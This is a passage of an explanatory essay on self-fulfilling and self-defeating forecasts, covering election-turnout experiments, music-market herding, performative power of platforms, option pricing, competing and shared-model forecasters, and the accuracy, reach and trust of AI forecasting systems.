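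A *strong* reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, because it involves a new idea. For example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents one that can. Harel concludes that a true public forecast is always impossible in such cases, which seems to go too far. If nobody can foresee a reaction, nobody can work out the accurate forecast, but one might still exist. A superhuman forecaster might also foresee some inventions that surprise everyone else. Harel himself notes that inventions can make unpublished forecasts wrong too.

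A reaction is *vicious* when people set out to make the forecast fail. Harel models this as a game in which a scientist announces a number and an opponent who controls the outcome then picks any other number, so the scientist always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show hers first, and they doubted that it mattered much in practice.

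Harel thinks deliberately defying a forecast may matter where governments control prices. If an official predicts how much wheat farmers will grow at the controlled price, they could deliberately grow less, creating a shortage that makes the price look too low. He admits that firms would hide such a plan, so it would be hard to confirm. Credibility doesn't help the forecaster in a contest like this, because her opponents can defy the forecast without believing it, as long as they hear it. The same is true of people who defy an AI's predictions about their own choices.

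### Election forecasts and voters who stay home

An election forecast could help or hurt the candidate it favors. A candidate who seems to be winning may attract donors and volunteers, as in Henshel's loop, but her supporters may also decide that she doesn't need their votes.

In the usual model of voting, a person votes if P × B + D > C. P is her chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is her sense of duty and C is the effort and expense of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

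Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts have this effect. They first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some her chance of winning, and some both. The two numbers came from the same imaginary polls, in which a 55% share of the vote meant an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55% share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

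In the second experiment, each of 1,171 players started with $15 and played five rounds on randomly chosen teams. In every round, players saw a forecast that the researchers had secretly picked at random, and they could pay $1 to vote for their team. Winning paid $2 and losing cost $2, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if her chance of deciding the result was above 25%.

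When the forecast put a team's chance of winning 20 points from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it fell by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. In a follow-up, telling players that the group was larger or smaller made no difference either, so they seem to have roughly judged whether their vote might matter rather than calculating the odds.

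A fall in turnout changes the result only if it is larger on one side, and the game showed no sign that favourites and underdogs reacted differently. Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect could still have been lopsided in 2016, because the websites that published these forecasts had mostly left-leaning readers. Suppose a candidate leads 51 to 49 and 60% of each side would normally vote. If a forecast gave her a 90% chance of winning and cut turnout by 6.9 points among the supporters who saw it, her lead would vanish once about a third of them had seen it. This assumes that the effect is as large in a real election as in the laboratory and that nobody on the other side reacts.

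The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute that followed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the experiment were underconfident. Gelman couldn't find evidence for this, although people who saw an 87% chance of winning did put the chance at only about 70% when asked. Matt Grossman suggested that people might lower a 75% chance to 65% in their heads and still picture a landslide.

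Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that win probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin. But across four studies with 854 people in total, he and Shen found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). A member of the *Projecting Confidence* team replied in the comments that 93% of people in the team's own survey had said they would vote, which left little room to detect an effect, whereas voting in the game cost money.

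Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's result was too noisy to be conclusive. He generally doubted that small interventions have large effects on voting, but noted that a small effect could change the result of a close election, and concluded, "I just don't know." Most evidence from real elections concerns more decisive news. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out.

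In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader suggested that forecasters should account for their own effect on the election, and another replied that several forecasts would then be valid. That could be true if forecasts draw voters and donors to the leader strongly enough. If forecasts mainly make her supporters complacent, a higher forecast lowers her real chance of winning, and only one forecast is accurate.

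It would be very hard to tell from election results which of these is happening. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper in which Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are any good. Measuring how forecasts change the results would probably take even more data.

### Songs that are too good to stay at the bottom

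Some outcomes move toward the forecast, but only up to a point. If no forecast could push a result below 40% or above 45%, every accurate forecast would lie between those numbers, however much people trusted the forecaster. Weather is the extreme case, because forecasts don't affect it at all.

Popularity lies somewhere in between, and the music experiment with the reversed ranking is the best test of it. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let 12,207 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands.

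The false ranking became true over time for most songs, and only the very best recovered. It also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because many of them started with bad ones.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed data from an online music market with about 14,000 users and found a likely reason. Listeners first decided which songs to try and then whether to download them. Other people's choices affected which songs listeners tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it.

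Suppose 40 of every 100 visitors try the top song and 10 try the bottom one. If the top song is bad and 10% of its listeners download it, it gets 4 downloads. If the bottom song is very good and half its listeners download it, it gets 5 and slowly catches up. If only 30% downloaded it, it would get 3 and fall further behind. A false ranking can therefore last between songs of fairly similar quality, but not between the best and the worst.

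*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another way the better option can recover. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead.

False praise may also last longer than false criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 website comments and randomly gave some of them a fake first vote. Comments given a positive vote got more positive votes than untouched ones. Those given a negative vote got more negative votes, but also enough extra positive ones to cancel the effect. So a forecaster might find it easier to make an ordinary comment popular than to make a good one unpopular.

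### Sorting questions by how people react

The number of forecasts that could be accurate depends on how the outcome would change if the same forecaster announced a slightly higher number to the same audience. If the outcome would fall, stay the same or rise by less than the forecast, whatever number she started from, at most one forecast is accurate. More trust won't add another unless it makes the outcome rise more for the same increase in the forecast. If the outcome would rise by more than the forecast over some range, several forecasts may be accurate. In the table, the forecaster can announce any number, and nearly everyone hears and believes her.

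| What she forecasts | When her forecast rises, the outcome | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Stays the same | One |
| Share of drivers on the bridge | Falls | One |
| Chance that the dam fails | Falls | One |
| Popularity of an average song | Rises, perhaps steeply | Perhaps several |
| Long-run popularity of the best song | Rises a little | Probably one |
| Withdrawals from an uninsured bank | Jumps at the tipping point | Two |
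| An election | Could rise or fall | Unknown |

For asset prices, whether more influence adds accurate forecasts depends on what the predictor forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast went wrong because of partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. A forecast that the betting price would rise could therefore have fulfilled itself that evening. A forecast of a Republican win could not have done so because most people had already voted, and the Democrats won.

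A famous investor's forecast can be right about prices but wrong about returns. Suppose private equity funds, which buy companies that aren't traded on a stock exchange, have ten possible investments that would return 12%, 11% and so on down to 3%. With enough money for all ten, they earn 7.5% on average. Then an investor with a brilliant record announces that private equity is overpriced and will earn only 5%. People sell their stakes at lower prices, as she would have predicted, and stop supplying new money. If the funds can now afford only their five best investments, those earn 10% on average, twice her forecast. Praise would lower returns by drawing in money that the funds would have to spend on worse companies.

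Markets also contain people who buy what others are buying and bargain hunters who sell when a price looks too high. The march formula gives a rough idea of how many followers a forecaster needs to have more than one accurate forecast. If a share m of the crowd follows the forecast and the rest do the opposite, the steepest slope is 2.5 × rc × (2m − 1). For a forecaster with r = c = 0.9, the slope exceeds 1 only if at least three quarters of the crowd are followers. Even if everybody hears her and believes her completely, she needs more than 70%. With fewer followers, she has one accurate forecast. She might gain others if bargain hunters, knowing that everyone else had heard her, decided it was safer to go along with the crowd.

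## One dominant predictor, several rivals and shared models

Important events usually have more than one forecaster. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast and several competing forecasts differ in how strongly they affect events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service with millions of users. If a competitor takes some of those drivers, each service reaches only part of the original audience and changes traffic less. The best forecast may also change, because drivers react to it less.

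### How far one firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and let z_f(u) be what she would do if the firm took some action f, such as changing its ranking algorithm. With N people, the firm's *performative power* is

P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist measures how different two behaviours are, E averages over chance, and sup_f picks out the action that moves people furthest.

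Suppose four viewers watch 2, 0, 1 and 5 hours of cooking videos a week. If the platform promoted cooking videos, they would watch 3, 1, 1 and 5 hours, an average change of 0.5. If it hid them, they would watch 1, 0, 0 and 2 hours, an average change of 1.25. If those are the only two actions available, the platform's performative power is the larger average, 1.25 hours. An investigator who could test only the promotion would still learn that the power is at least 0.5 hours, without knowing anything about prices or competitors.

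Power measures how far a firm can move people, not how many accurate forecasts it has. With r = c = 0.9, the march forecaster and the bridge forecaster can each change what 44% of people do, so both have a power of 0.44, even though the first has three accurate forecasts and the second has one.

Hardt and colleagues showed that when people adapt to a monopolist's rule in order to be accepted, its power over them is limited by how much more acceptance is worth to them than their best alternative. Suppose promotion by a video platform is worth $100 to a creator, and she could earn $60 elsewhere. She will spend at most $40 on changing her videos to suit the algorithm. If we measure changes by what they cost, the platform's power is at most $80 per creator. The limit is twice $40 because a creator who spent $40 changing her videos in one direction might, under a different rule, have spent $40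 changing them in the opposite direction. The result assumes that creators know the rule and respond rationally. A platform has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each creator, because it can then push each one to her limit.

With two competing firms, each firm's power can fall to zero, but this requires stronger assumptions. The firms must offer identical services, and people must always choose the one that treats them better. Each firm accepts people who score above a cut-off, and in equilibrium both have lowered their cut-offs as far as they can without running at a loss. If one firm raised its cut-off, people would go to the other and nobody would need to change her behaviour.

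This result probably does not carry over to forecasts. Applicants leave a strict firm because they want to be accepted, but people read a forecast to find out what will happen. In a coordination game, a reader also gains by following the forecast that everyone else follows, which favours the largest forecaster.

### An experiment with search results

A search engine's ranking is a kind of forecast, because the first result is the page the engine predicts people will want. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how far a ranking can redirect clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this effect in *An engine not a camera* (2024), using a browser extension that volunteers installed.

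Whenever a volunteer searched on Google, the extension randomly showed her either the normal page or one of six altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. If she repeated a search, she got the same version. Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers cleaned the data. Nearly 99% of those were on Google and the rest on Bing.

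Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second, or 44% fewer clicks. When it moved down two places, it lost 27 percentage points. The loss was larger when advertisements and shopping boxes also appeared above it, and on searches that normally show a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

Whichever of the first three results the extension put on top got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of these rankings were close to stable, so clicks would give an engine little reason to change its ranking. This is some of the best evidence that a real predictor can have several self-fulfilling predictions, at least about which result will be the most popular. Quality still mattered, because Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the others did there. The volunteers were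 a small group the researchers had contacted personally, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

A search engine's power over a market depends on the effect of its page on users multiplied by its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that 80% of a shopping site's search visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. If demotion removes about 53% of those visits, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. If a rival engine cut Google's share of the visitors to 40%, the figure would fall to about 15%, even if each Google user reacted as before.

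### Why ordinary records are a poor guide

The extension could measure a ranking's effect because it changed the order at random. Ordinary records rarely allow this. Suppose a bank's model rates everyone with a low income as risky, the bank charges them more interest, and many of them default. The higher interest may have caused the defaults, or these people may have been likely to default anyway. The bank never charged similar people the lower rate, so its records can't separate the two explanations. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) also note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that a lender's later data may include only the people whose loans it approved.

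Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which records can be enough:

- The model's predictions contain some randomness, so similar people get different predictions.
- The model gives only a few possible outputs, such as "high" or "low". Two people just either side of a cut-off are then almost alike but get different predictions.
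- The model is much more complicated than the direct effect of people's characteristics on their outcomes. If outcomes follow the model's irregular ups and downs, that part of them must come from the predictions.

In all three, somebody must also have recorded the predictions, which organisations often don't do.

Ignoring the effect can lead to large errors when a new model replaces an old one. If outcomes move half a point for every point in the prediction, a new model whose predictions are 20 points higher will raise outcomes by 10 points, and no one could foresee this from the old records. Someone who publishes a single forecast for a whole country is worse off than the bank, because she can't show different numbers to different readers and still have one public forecast.

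### A formula that a whole market used

Many separate firms can have the influence of a single predictor if they all use the same model. The best-known possible example is the formula for pricing options. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price on or before a given date. MacKenzie (2006) recounts in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973. In the same year, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their pricing formula, and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, published related work.

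Traders who trust the formula can push prices towards it. If an option costs more than the formula implies, they sell it and buy shares to offset the risk, and their selling brings the price down. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that prices did not fit the theory at first but came to fit it, partly because of this trading and partly because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate.

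MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, quotes Stephen Ross's 1987 judgement that option pricing was the most successful theory in economics at explaining the data. On 19 October that year, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Brisset dates the option-pricing formula's empirical success on the Chicago exchange from 1973 to 1987. Since the crash, options that pay out if the whole market falls sharply have usually cost more than the formula implies.

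A simpler explanation is that the formula was right for a time. It assumes that share prices move smoothly, which may have been close enough to the truth until the day they moved abruptly. The history of trading before 1973 is another reason not to give the formula too much credit. Mixon (2009) found that the boom in trading did not bring an equally sharp change in every aspect of pricing, because traders were already valuing and hedging options in ways that the model formalised and refined. He attributes the boom mainly to the new exchange and gives the model a supporting role. Both explanations could be partly true, and to separate them we would need to know how prices would have behaved if traders had adopted a different formula or none.

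Even if the formula did partly fulfil itself, probably only a narrow range of other formulas could have done the same. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie himself describes as "crude" the claim that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. If a famous economist's formula had priced options at half of what it costs a seller to cover the risk, sellers who used it would have lost money, and anyone who ignored it could have profited by buying from them.

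### Whether rivals leave only one accurate forecast

In the march example, a forecaster with r = c = 0.9 can accurately announce a turnout of 7%, 50% or 93%. If her audience is instead split equally among three rivals with the same credibility, each has a reach of 0.3 and an rc of 0.27. That is below the 0.4 needed for a choice of accurate forecasts, so once two rivals have announced theirs, the third has only one accurate forecast. If the first two announce 7% and the third announces 93%, turnout is 36% and the third forecast is 57 points too high.

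But the town still has three possible outcomes, a turnout of 7%, 50% or 93%. All three rivals are predicting the same turnout, so they can all be right only if they announce the same number, and then they affect the town exactly as the single forecaster did. With competition, though, a forecaster can no longer choose among these outcomes alone.

Competition does reduce the incentive to announce an inaccurate forecast to get a better score. In the earlier example, where announcing p made the real probability 0.3 + 0.5p, a lone forecaster scored best by announcing 100%. If several forecasters have equal audiences, the average of their forecasts takes the place of p. Two rivals who each want the best score would then both announce 70%, and the real probability would be 65%. Ten would announce about 61.1%, and the real probability would be about 60.6%. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version,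 in which equal firms approach a stable point as their number grows. If the firms colluded, they would regain a monopolist's power and could return to the forecast that scores best.

A rival can also restrict a larger forecaster by refusing to change its forecast. Suppose one forecaster reaches 60% of the town and another reaches 30%, both with a credibility of 0.9. As long as the smaller one keeps forecasting 7%, the larger one's only accurate forecast is 7%. If the smaller one instead announces the previous turnout, it doesn't restrict the larger one in this way. In the table, both forecasters start at 7%. Then one switches to 93% and stays there, while the other keeps announcing the previous turnout.

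| March | Turnout if the larger forecaster sticks to 93% | Turnout if the smaller one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 87% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 61% |
| 4 | 93% | 78% |
| 5 | 93% | 90% |
| 6 | 93% | 93% |

The stubborn forecaster gets the high turnout whether it is the larger or the smaller one, because the other corrects its forecast and its readers follow. The larger forecaster has to miss by 29 points and then by 6 before its forecast comes true. The smaller one has to miss by 57, 46, 32, 15 and 3 points, and would probably lose its readers' trust first. A dominant forecaster's advantage is that it loses much less credibility while leading the others.

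### Oracles that predict each other

One way to keep an oracle's influence out of its forecast, much as Maxwell suggested, is to have it answer as if nobody would see the answer. Hudson and Treutlein describe how this can fail with two such oracles. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each build one and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle treats its own answer as hidden but DeepMind's as public, so it has to predict DeepMind's forecast and how people will react to it. DeepMind's oracle does the same in reverse. The two forecasts are consistent with each other only at a fixed point.

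Suppose the same 90% of the town follows both oracles' forecasts of turnout at the march, and would rely on either oracle if the other were hidden. The first oracle considers predicting 55%. If people read that forecast, turnout would be 60%, so the second oracle predicts 60%. The first then has to predict 69%, and the two keep adjusting until they reach 93%. If the first oracle had started at 45%, they would have ended up at 7%. Although each oracle ignores its own influence, the pair settles on the same self-fulfilling forecasts as a single oracle that takes its influence into account.

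The result is different if the oracles have separate audiences. Suppose three oracles each reach their own 30% of the town. Each leaves out its own readers' reaction, so all three could settle on a forecast of 26%. But when they all publish it, turnout is only 15%, about 11 points lower than they predicted.

A single oracle could have a similar problem if it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people who want an important answer would probably build another oracle and ask it instead. The first oracle then has to predict the second's answer, and the second has to predict a third's. Having the oracle assume a world where nobody can build one would avoid this, but they say that nobody knows how to train a system to do that, and the assumed world might be too unlike ours for the predictions to be useful.

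Two oracles don't always reach the same fixed point. Suppose each reaches a different 45% of the town. One forecasts 93% turnout and the other 7%, each expecting the other to make the same forecast as its own. Turnout is then 50%, and each is wrong by 43 points. The oracles face their own coordination game, which is easier to solve if they can see each other's forecasts or reason in the same way.

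### When rivals share a model

Suppose ten forecasting services each reach 9% of the town and have a credibility of 0.9. Seven of them run on the same model and always give the same answer, so the town has only four independent predictors. Together those seven have a reach of 0.63 and an rc of 0.57. If the other three keep forecasting 50%, the shared model could accurately forecast about 24%, 50% or 76%. Any of the seven would have only one accurate forecast if it used its own model.

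This can happen without collusion if the companies license the same model, train different models on much the same text, or copy whichever method has the best record. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one reason competing firms might act together, and a shared model can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

The similarity of different AI models' answers therefore matters as much as the number of companies selling them. Mistakes are a better measure of similarity than overall agreement, because two excellent models will agree on most ordinary questions by both being right. When two unrelated models both get a four-option multiple-choice question wrong, they should pick the same wrong answer about a third of the time, if the wrong options are equally tempting. If they match much more often, they probably share something besides knowledge of the right answer, although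 some wrong answers are tempting to everybody.

A more direct test would use questions like the startup question, where any of several forecasts would prove accurate if made, and record which one each model gives. If models from different companies nearly always gave the low forecast, a founder who consulted three of them would get the same self-fulfilling answer three times and might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

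## How accurate, widely used and trusted AI forecasters are

A predictor needs an audience that believes it before several different forecasts could each come true if it made them. On one-off questions, it also needs skill to find even one such forecast. AI systems have become much more skilled at forecasting in the past two years. Researchers know far less about how many people hear AI forecasts, and how much they believe them, than about how accurate the forecasts are.

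### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. According to Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, ForecastBench uses both market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and dataset questions, which it generates automatically from databases such as Yahoo Finance.

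The main measure of accuracy is squared error, also called the Brier score, adjusted for how hard each question is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best AI system 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, a gap of about a year's progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it probably already had. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41), though this doesn't show that the two are equal.

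The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with old human forecasts. The institute's researchers list the same caveat and plan to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) found that ForecastBench shows entrants each market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest. The superforecasters' score rests on only 57 resolved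 market questions.

ForecastBench also tests basic versions of AI models with and without the market price. On its index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. If they had copied the price, they would have scored about 70.9.

A market price is roughly what people already expect, so a chatbot that mostly repeats market prices could be accurate, popular and trusted without affecting events much, at least if its users already follow the market. Similarly, in the march formula, announcing the baseline leaves turnout unchanged, whatever the predictor's reach and credibility.

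More elaborate systems do their own research. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater describe a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event and uses a supervising AI to reconcile them. They report that it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs its own contests, found that people kept their lead for longer. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares bots with Metaculus's professional forecasters over four successive quarters. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 points in the fourth (a gap that could be due to chance) and 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

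The site also holds a Metaculus Cup every season, in which people and bots answer the same fifty or so questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, but a bot won it on 5 September.

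The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also came second and fifth. Entrants had to predict, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

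The win is less decisive than it sounds, because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and luck matters a lot over fifty questions. A forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But he also said that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, which he did not believe a year earlier.

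### Questions that test influence

Nearly all of these results concern events that the forecasters couldn't affect, such as an outbreak or an oil price, so they measure how well a system predicts the baseline. To find an accurate forecast far from the baseline, a predictor has to predict how people would respond to a number it has never announced.

That requires a *conditional* forecast, like the engineer's forecasts for the dam with and without repairs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI probably still trailed the top superforecasters.

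Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Turnout may tend to be high when a forecaster announces a high number only because she announces high numbers when she expects high turnout. She needs a *causal* forecast, which gives the turnout that would follow if she changed only the announcement. Nobody can rerun an election to check such a forecast, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

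The tests also cover only short periods. Forecasts in the Cup extend about four months ahead, and ForecastBench begins to score new dataset forecasts after about ten days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. Both human and AI superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander cites their forecast from earlier in the summer, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems) during 2026.

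In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment notes that the benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions. Even a very good score is therefore only indirect evidence that a system could forecast a number, such as the turnout at a march.

### How many people hear an AI forecast

OpenAI put its weekly users at about 1.2 billion in September 2026, but any one forecast reaches far fewer people, because people mostly use chatbots for things other than forecasts and each answer is private. Two people who ask the same question may get different numbers, and neither knows what the other was told, so the answers lack the extra weight that people give to a public signal.

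Suppose 90% of the town use the same assistant but only 5% of the town ask it about the march. Its reach for that question is 0.05. Several forecasts could be accurate only if reach times credibility (rc) was above 0.4, so even if people believed the assistant completely, more than 40% of the town would have to ask it about the march and get the same answer.

Far fewer people buy forecasts from specialist companies. In the Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Mantic forecasts likely regulatory changes for a large American company and has worked for the British government. None of this shows how many people use the forecasts. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites a report that 37% of British government departments were using AI and another 37% were testing or planning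 it, but those figures cover all uses of AI.

Falling prices could change this quickly. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. When Alexander asked the startup FutureSearch how likely Americans were to have half as many respiratory infections by 2040, its system gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

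A forecaster with few customers can still have high reach if those customers control the outcome. If twenty traders do nearly all the business in an obscure market and nine of them buy the same forecast, the forecaster's reach is about 0.45. Hedge funds rarely disclose which forecasts they use, so an outsider would have trouble finding such a market.

### Whether AI forecasts have moved markets

Mantic's cofounder Toby Shevlane said that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because some of his customers use it when they decide what to trade. That is plausible, but he sells the forecasts and didn't measure their effect. Customers might have made the same trades without the forecasts.

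One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. This suggests that his system's forecasts were often more accurate than the market price, though luck may have helped. It doesn't suggest that the system changed the events, since a bet on a hantavirus outbreak has no effect on who catches the virus. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it.

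Someone who bets that an event will happen pushes up its market price, so everyone who checks the market sees a number closer to the bettor's forecast. Other AI systems check it too. Among the best-placed ForecastBench entries, Dominus found one in which 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. If one AI's bets moved a price and three others repeated that price as their forecast, a reader could get four matching answers, just as they could from competing systems built on the same model. The betting system's forecast might therefore reach many people who had never heard of it.

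Several people have warned that this influence could make forecasts fulfil themselves. Pérez-Ortiz calls it a critical risk because forecasts could sway officials, markets or the public. *AI forecasting bots incoming*, written by the developers of an earlier bot, lists self-fulfilling prophecies among that bot's limitations, along with people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Neither source gives a measured case of a forecast fulfilling itself.

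### Trust in an AI that predicts your choice

The most direct evidence about trust comes from experiments in which an AI predicts what the participant will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about an expert predictor, into a game for money. The player can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She doesn't see the prediction before she chooses, and the researchers tell her that her choice can't change what is already in the box.

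Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only box B, whatever B contains. Someone who believes the AI can foresee her choice may still take only B, reasoning that people who do so will usually find $3 in it.

Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people in total. In the first, half the players saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and half saw a random picker wheel that decided what went into box B. The second also compared an AI with a random device. Some players in the AI group first answered eight questions from a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to end by claiming that it knew what the player would do next. The third used imaginary decisions, such as whether to interview at another company when an employer has already based its decision on a prediction of whether you would.

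| Study | People | Chance or no predictor | AI predictor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% | Not tested |
| 2: boxes | 601 | 15.3% | 45.0% (42.0% after the chat) | Not tested |
| 3: imaginary decisions | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The percentages are the shares of people who gave up the guaranteed gain. Across the first two studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Chatting with the AI made no significant difference. A human expert had a somewhat larger effect than the AI, so people weren't responding only to the technology.

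About 43% of the players with an AI predictor took only box B, and each lost $1 by doing so. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, these choices cut the group's earnings by 10.7% if the AI always predicted that people would take only B. They cut earnings by 42.9% if it always predicted both, because each player could then win at most $1.

Players in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, although the researchers had told them nothing about its accuracy. That is too low to justify taking only box B, even on the reasoning that favours doing so. If the AI is right with probability q, the expected payoff is $3q for taking only B and $1 + $3(1 − q) for taking both, so taking only B looks better when q is above two thirds. Some players may have trusted the AI much more than the average. But players who took one box and players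 who took two gave similar estimates, so trust in the AI's accuracy can't explain the choice by itself.

The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, without using an AI. After each of the five rounds in the fourth study, they told 100 players that the AI had predicted "only B" and another 101 that it had predicted "both". The accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds.

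In the second group, anyone who took only B found it empty, and many switched to taking both, which made the fixed prediction correct more often. By the last round, 30.6% still took only B, so the prediction was right for about 69% of the group. In the first group, the share taking only B stayed about the same, and the overall figure implies that it ended near 49%. The average of 69% and 49% is 59%.

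Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. That description fits the players predicted to take only B better than those predicted to take both, who had an ordinary financial reason to switch once they found box B empty. In the second study, about 85% of people took both boxes when a random device filled box B. Believing that an AI was involved seems to have made the prediction of "both" less accurate at first, though its accuracy later partly recovered. The prediction of "only B" would have been right for only about 15% of people playing against a random device, but it ended up right for about half.

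The players' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% even as its record improved. They didn't trust it more, so Henshel's loop didn't start, though five rounds may have been too few for that. An observer who saw only the record could still conclude that the AI was improving.

### People who see the prediction first

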